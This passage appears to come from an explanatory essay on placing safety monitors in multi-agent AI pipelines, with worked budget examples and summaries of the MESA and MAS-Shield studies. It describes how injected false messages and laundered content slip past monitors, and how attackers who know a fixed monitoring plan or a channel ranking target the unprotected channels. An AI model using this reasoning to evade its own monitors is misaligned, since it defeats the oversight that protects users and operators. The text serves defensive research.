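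In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the problem grows with time, because long use of automated systems erodes the critical thinking that oversight depends on. They draw on earlier research into automation. If they are right, a team can't treat a reviewer's attention as fixed when dividing it among roles, because a heavy load of routine approvals may leave the reviewer less able to judge the next plan.

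Supervision can sometimes save more computation than it uses. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Wasting Your Tokens*, consider that having a model supervise every interaction would take too much computation. They use a simple program to check for errors, repetitive behaviour and very long tool results, and call in a supervising model only when one of these appears. On the GAIA benchmark, the supervisor shortened the long results and stopped the repetitive loops. The system processed about 30% less text than it did without supervision and solved the same share of tasks, 50.9%.

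But a cheap trigger saves money only on the problems its designers anticipated, and this program is designed to detect waste. The stranger's advice to switch off the signature check is short, causes no error and repeats nothing, so the program probably wouldn't flag it for review.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Some invented figures for the upgrade pipeline show how the best division depends on the attacker. Suppose an undetected attack costs the team 100 if it enters at the planner, 80 at the coder, 40 at the browser and 20 at the summarizer. A monitor catches 80% of the attacks it inspects. The inspected shares of the four roles' work can add up to 2, which is enough to check two roles completely, or half of what each of the four does. For an attack that enters at a given role:

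- Expected loss = damage × (1 − 0.8 × share inspected)

If the monitor inspects half of the coder's work, for example, an attack there costs 80 × (1 − 0.4) = 48 on average.

Suppose also that the team knows where attacks usually enter, and expects this to continue.

| Role | Damage | Share of attacks | Average loss without monitoring | Saved by full inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 100 | 2% | 2.0 | 1.6 |
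| Coder | 80 | 8% | 6.4 | 5.1 |
| Browser | 40 | 70% | 28.0 | 22.4 |
| Summarizer | 20 | 20% | 4.0 | 3.2 |

Without monitoring, the average attack causes a loss of 40.4, the sum of the fourth column. The best plan is to inspect everything the browser and the coder do, which cuts the loss to 12.9. Inspecting half of every role's work would cut it only to 24.2. The planner gets no monitoring because so few attacks enter there, even though an attack there does the most damage.

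### An attacker who can choose

That plan makes sense against attackers who don't know or care how the team monitors, such as someone who plants the same bad advice on hundreds of web pages. An attacker who studied the pipeline, as anyone could with Google's agent toolkit, would find the gap. If they could enter at the planner, they would, and every attack would then cause a loss of 100.

The team can prepare for this by making its worst case as mild as possible. It moves inspection toward whichever role offers the attacker the most, until the best remaining targets are equally attractive. If V is the loss at that point, each inspected role needs this share:

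- Share inspected = (1 − V ÷ damage) ÷ 0.8

The shares add up to 2 when V is 29.5. The planner gets 0.88, the coder 0.79 and the browser 0.33. The summarizer gets nothing because an attack there does only 20 in damage even without monitoring.

These shares protect against a clever attacker, but they put much of the budget in the wrong place if attackers are careless and attacks keep arriving in the old proportions, mostly at the browser. The loss is then 27.6 per attack, which is more than twice the loss under the first plan and slightly more than the loss with equal shares.

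Game theorists call this kind of problem a security game. The defender sets the odds of inspection, and the attacker learns those odds before picking a target. The solution works only if the attacker can't predict the individual checks. A share of 0.33 means the monitor checks a third of the browser's messages, chosen at random. If it always checked the messages from the same few websites, an attacker could use a different site.

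### When every role can do the same damage

So far, each role has had its own level of damage. Content laundering removes much of the difference. Suppose that text entering through the browser or the summarizer can become one of the planner's instructions, so that an attack costs 100 at any of these three roles. The previous shares would leave the summarizer unwatched, and an attacker could use it to cause the full loss of 100. The team would have to start again:

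| | Planner | Coder | Browser | Summarizer | Worst loss | Worst loss with equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without laundering | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0 | 29.5 | 60 |
| With laundering | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 56.5 | 60 |

Varying the shares by role halves the worst loss when there is no laundering, but reduces it by only 3.5 when there is. A team unsure of its damage estimates might reasonably give every role the same share and accept that small difference.

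The coder now has the lowest share, despite having the most dangerous tools, under the assumption that each attack is checked only by the monitor at the role where it enters. The assumption is realistic when laundering disguises an attack so well that later monitors can't recognise it, as could happen with the signature check.

Suppose instead that the planner's monitor can still catch 80% of the attacks that arrive through the browser or the summarizer. The team should then inspect everything the planner and the coder do and ignore the other two roles, which would limit its worst loss to 20. Laundering is therefore a reason for equal oversight only to the extent that it hides the attack from later monitors. Labels that show where content came from would make it safer to concentrate monitoring on a few roles.

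*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) describes two similar situations for public goods, which are benefits that a whole group shares. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone gets the smallest amount that any member provides, as when a sea wall protects a town only up to the height of its lowest section. Under the best-shot rule, everyone gets the largest amount that any member provides. The weakest-link rule fits a pipeline in which an attacker can do equal damage from any role, and the best-shot rule fits one in which several monitors could each recognise the attack.

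Hirshleifer studied people who decide separately how much to contribute, whereas one team that controls all the monitors can move its budget as it likes. But if different companies supply the agents, each may be tempted to leave the expensive checks to the others.

### Which channels carry the damage?

The example assumes that the damage from each position is known. In *MESA*, Li, Domico and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate that damage before any attack, but for channels instead of roles. Their main test was a simulated customer-service system with five agents, one each for customer contact, the database, company policies, transactions and supervision. The system had to approve or deny refund, exchange and repair requests in 20 invented cases. Each agent saw only the records its role required.

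The researchers measured how much each channel mattered by replacing its messages with plausible false information and recording how often a correct decision became a wrong one. For example, a false report from the database agent could turn a refusal into an approval. The top 20% of channels by this measure accounted for 59% of all successful attacks, compared with the 20% expected if every channel mattered equally.

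That ranking is known only after attacking every channel, which most teams can't do to their own system before deciding what to monitor. MESA therefore predicts the ranking from eight measurements that need no attacks. Six describe the network, including how many of the shortest routes between agents use the channel and whether a message could take another route. The other two measure how much the system's accuracy falls in trial runs on ordinary tasks, one when the researchers remove the channel and the other when they replace its messages with empty filler.

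MESA converts each measurement to a rank between 0 and 1, where 1 is the riskiest, and averages them:

- Score of a channel = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r₈) ÷ 8

The researchers also tried weights learned from attack results, which did no better than this plain average.

The top 20% of channels by this score included 42.9% of the successful attacks, compared with 22.0% for a random choice. Using the six network measurements alone captured 24.9%. A diagram of which agents talk to each other was therefore almost useless for placing monitors, and most of the useful information came from the trial runs. A list of role names may be no better, because it also leaves out which messages the final decision depends on.

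Li and colleagues then added a real detector, which checked whether the other evidence available to the receiving agent supported the claims in a message. If it didn't, the system replaced the message with a neutral placeholder and continued.

| Channels monitored | Attacks prevented | Accuracy on harmless tasks | Detector calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20% by MESA | 32.2% | 93.3% | 3,105 |
| Random 20% | 14.0% | 97.4% | 2,925 |
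| Top 40% by MESA | 33.1% | 92.0% | 6,008 |
| Random 40% | 21.6% | 94.7% | 5,944 |
| All | 34.0% | 90.9% | 13,990 |

Monitoring the top 20% of channels prevented nearly as many attacks as monitoring all of them, with less than a quarter of the detector calls and about 42% of the running time. Extending monitoring to the top 40% prevented almost no additional attacks.

The estimates are imprecise because they come from only ten combinations of model and network. The 95% confidence interval runs from 21% to 44% for MESA's choice and from 0.1% to 29% for the random one. The networks were also tiny, so a fifth of the channels meant one out of four in a simple chain and two out of ten in the hierarchy.

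The accuracy column shows a drawback of concentrating monitoring on important channels that the worked example leaves out. The detector wrongly flagged about 14% of harmless messages under every plan, but accuracy fell further when the monitored channels were the important ones. A false alarm on a critical channel can remove the fact that the decision depended on, so the roles that most deserve strict monitoring may also be the ones where false alarms do the most damage.

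The detector was also weak. It stopped only about a third of attacks even when it covered every channel, so better placement could not have raised the total much. A team with a monitor this weak should probably improve it before deciding where to put it. After Anthropic gave its classifier more information about the code repository it was protecting, among other changes, the classifier's miss rate on a set of synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Wider coverage would not have fixed those misses, or the most common failure in an earlier Anthropic test, in which the classifier recognised a dangerous action but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it.

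### When agents share the same information

MESA worked far less well on a second test, in which five agents wrote short programs. The channels it chose included only 1.2 percentage points more of the successful attacks than randomly chosen channels did. Li and colleagues attribute this to the fact that every agent had the full program specification and could check messages against it. In customer service, the supervisor had no other source for checking the database agent's report.

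Some channels in the programming test still mattered more than others, since a ranking based on the actual attack results did much better than MESA. MESA couldn't identify those channels in advance. A team whose agents all read the same documents therefore has less to gain from such a ranking, and may also be at less risk from false messages. In a third test, where identical agents debated a question they could all see, false messages succeeded at most about 7% of the time. In the customer service test, their average success rate reached 35% when the agents formed a chain.

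The upgrade pipeline falls between these cases. The coder and the planner could both have access to the repository, but only the browser has read the web page, so the other agents depend on its report. This is another reason to check the channel that carries the browser's findings, although that channel would be less critical if the planner had a second source.

Li and colleagues also considered which channels an attacker could reach. False messages between internal agents did the most damage, succeeding about 70% of the time in one arrangement, but sending them requires control of an internal agent or the link between agents. Attacks through channels that an outsider could influence more easily succeeded 5% to 18% of the time. Reports from the database misled other agents more often than messages from the customer-facing agent, because the other agents treated database records as facts.

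When the researchers limited the attacker to reachable channels, the ranking helped much less. In a system with a central hub, protecting the highest-ranked reachable channels lowered the attacker's success rate from 16.3% to 10.4%. In three of the other five arrangements, it made no difference. The headline comparison of 32.2% with 14.0% therefore probably overstates what a team would gain against an ordinary outsider.

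The ranking and detection tests used only small models, with at most about nine billion parameters, and the largest current models might reject more of the false messages. When Li and colleagues rebuilt the customer-service system in LangGraph, a widely used toolkit for connecting agents, MESA's scores still matched the measured risk of each channel fairly well. They recommend repeating the ranking after any change to the system's components, which adds to the work of running a selective policy.

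### When the attacker knows where the monitors are

Attackers can also use a ranking of channels to choose which ones to corrupt. In customer service, an attacker who corrupted the two channels with the highest MESA scores succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 35% for two random channels. Li and colleagues advise teams to treat the ranking as sensitive.

They also tested two kinds of informed attacker. In each test, the defender protected two channels and the attacker corrupted three. One kind of attacker knew the ranking and targeted the top channels. The other also knew the defender's rule and targeted the highest-ranked channels that the rule left unprotected. The table gives attack success rates, averaged over two models and three sparse networks.

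| How the defender picks two channels | Attacker knows the ranking | Attacker also knows the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Always the top two | 9.2% | 58.3% |
| At random from all channels | 14.7% | 55.0% |
| At random from the top three | 11.4% | 58.1% |
| At random from the top four | 12.8% | 47.8% |

Always protecting the top two channels was the best policy against the less informed attacker, but against the informed one it was slightly worse than ignoring the ranking. This is as the worked example would suggest, since an attacker who knows a fixed plan knows exactly which channel is unprotected.

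Choosing at random from the top four channels recovered part of the loss and gave up only 3.6 percentage points against the less informed attacker. But the evidence for this policy is weak. One of the three networks was a chain with only four channels, where picking from the top four is the same as picking from all of them. The advantage over a fully random choice must therefore come from the other two networks or from chance, and the researchers repeated each random policy with only three sets of draws. Even the best policy let nearly half of the informed attacks succeed.

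In a pipeline with fixed roles, random selection would leave no role completely safe to attack. The team might check most of the browser's notes and a small random sample of the summarizer's pages, drawing a new sample for each task. An attacker who knew the policy would still prefer the summarizer, but could no longer count on avoiding a check.

### Choosing agents by their place in the network

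MAS-Shield similarly scores each agent on how many others it communicates with, how often it lies on the shortest route between two others, and how quickly it can reach the rest. It adds the three scores and audits the 30% of agents with the highest totals. In a pipeline with a central planner, the planner would always rank first, regardless of its exposure or the workers' tools.

Each audit starts with three small models that pass or flag the agent's output. If any model flags it, a panel of larger models votes on it. In tests without an attacker, the small models alone raised false alarms on 10.9% to 12.7% of outputs, and adding the panel reduced this to between 1.9% and 3.1%. When an audit finds an error, the system also checks the agents that supplied the information, working backwards toward the source.

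Wang and colleagues compared three ways of choosing which agents to audit in groups with one malicious agent. They measured how many common-sense questions the agents answered correctly.

| Arrangement | No defense | Random agents | Most central agents | All agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 67.9% | 87.7% | 90.6% | 91.0% |
| Ring | 65.4% | 87.2% | 87.6% | 87.4% |
| Fully connected | 68.8% | 90.1% | 90.1% | 90.4% |
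| Star (one central agent) | 68.7% | 85.7% | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| Tree | 65.3% | 86.4% | 89.3% | 90.2% |

As in MESA, a selective policy worked nearly as well as checking everything. But most of the improvement did not depend on which agents were audited. Auditing randomly selected agents raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on average, and choosing the central agents instead added about two more. That choice mattered most in the star, where it added five points, and hardly at all in the ring and the fully connected group, where every agent has the same position.

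Random checks did much better here than in MESA, where they prevented 14.0% of attacks. The backward search may be one reason, since auditing an innocent agent can lead to the guilty one. The auditors were also stronger than MESA's detector, and a wrong answer to a common-sense question is easier to recognise than a false database record that nobody else can check.

The two studies also had different results for the network diagram, which was a fair guide in the star and nearly useless in customer service, perhaps because the tasks differ. When agents answer general questions together, any of them could work out the answer, so they differ mainly in how far their mistakes spread. In customer service, one agent can be the only one that has the deciding fact. The upgrade pipeline is more like customer service, because neither the planner nor the coder can work out from general knowledge what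 version 4 requires.

MAS-Shield picks its auditors at random, so that corrupt ones can't arrange to check their accomplices, but it picks the agents to audit by a fixed formula. Anyone who could map the network could calculate which 70% of the agents escape a direct audit. The backward search offers some protection, but only if an auditor further along notices something wrong. If the malicious agent's claim has turned into a reasonable-looking requirement by then, the auditor may see nothing wrong, and a random check on the original agent would have had a better chance of catching it.
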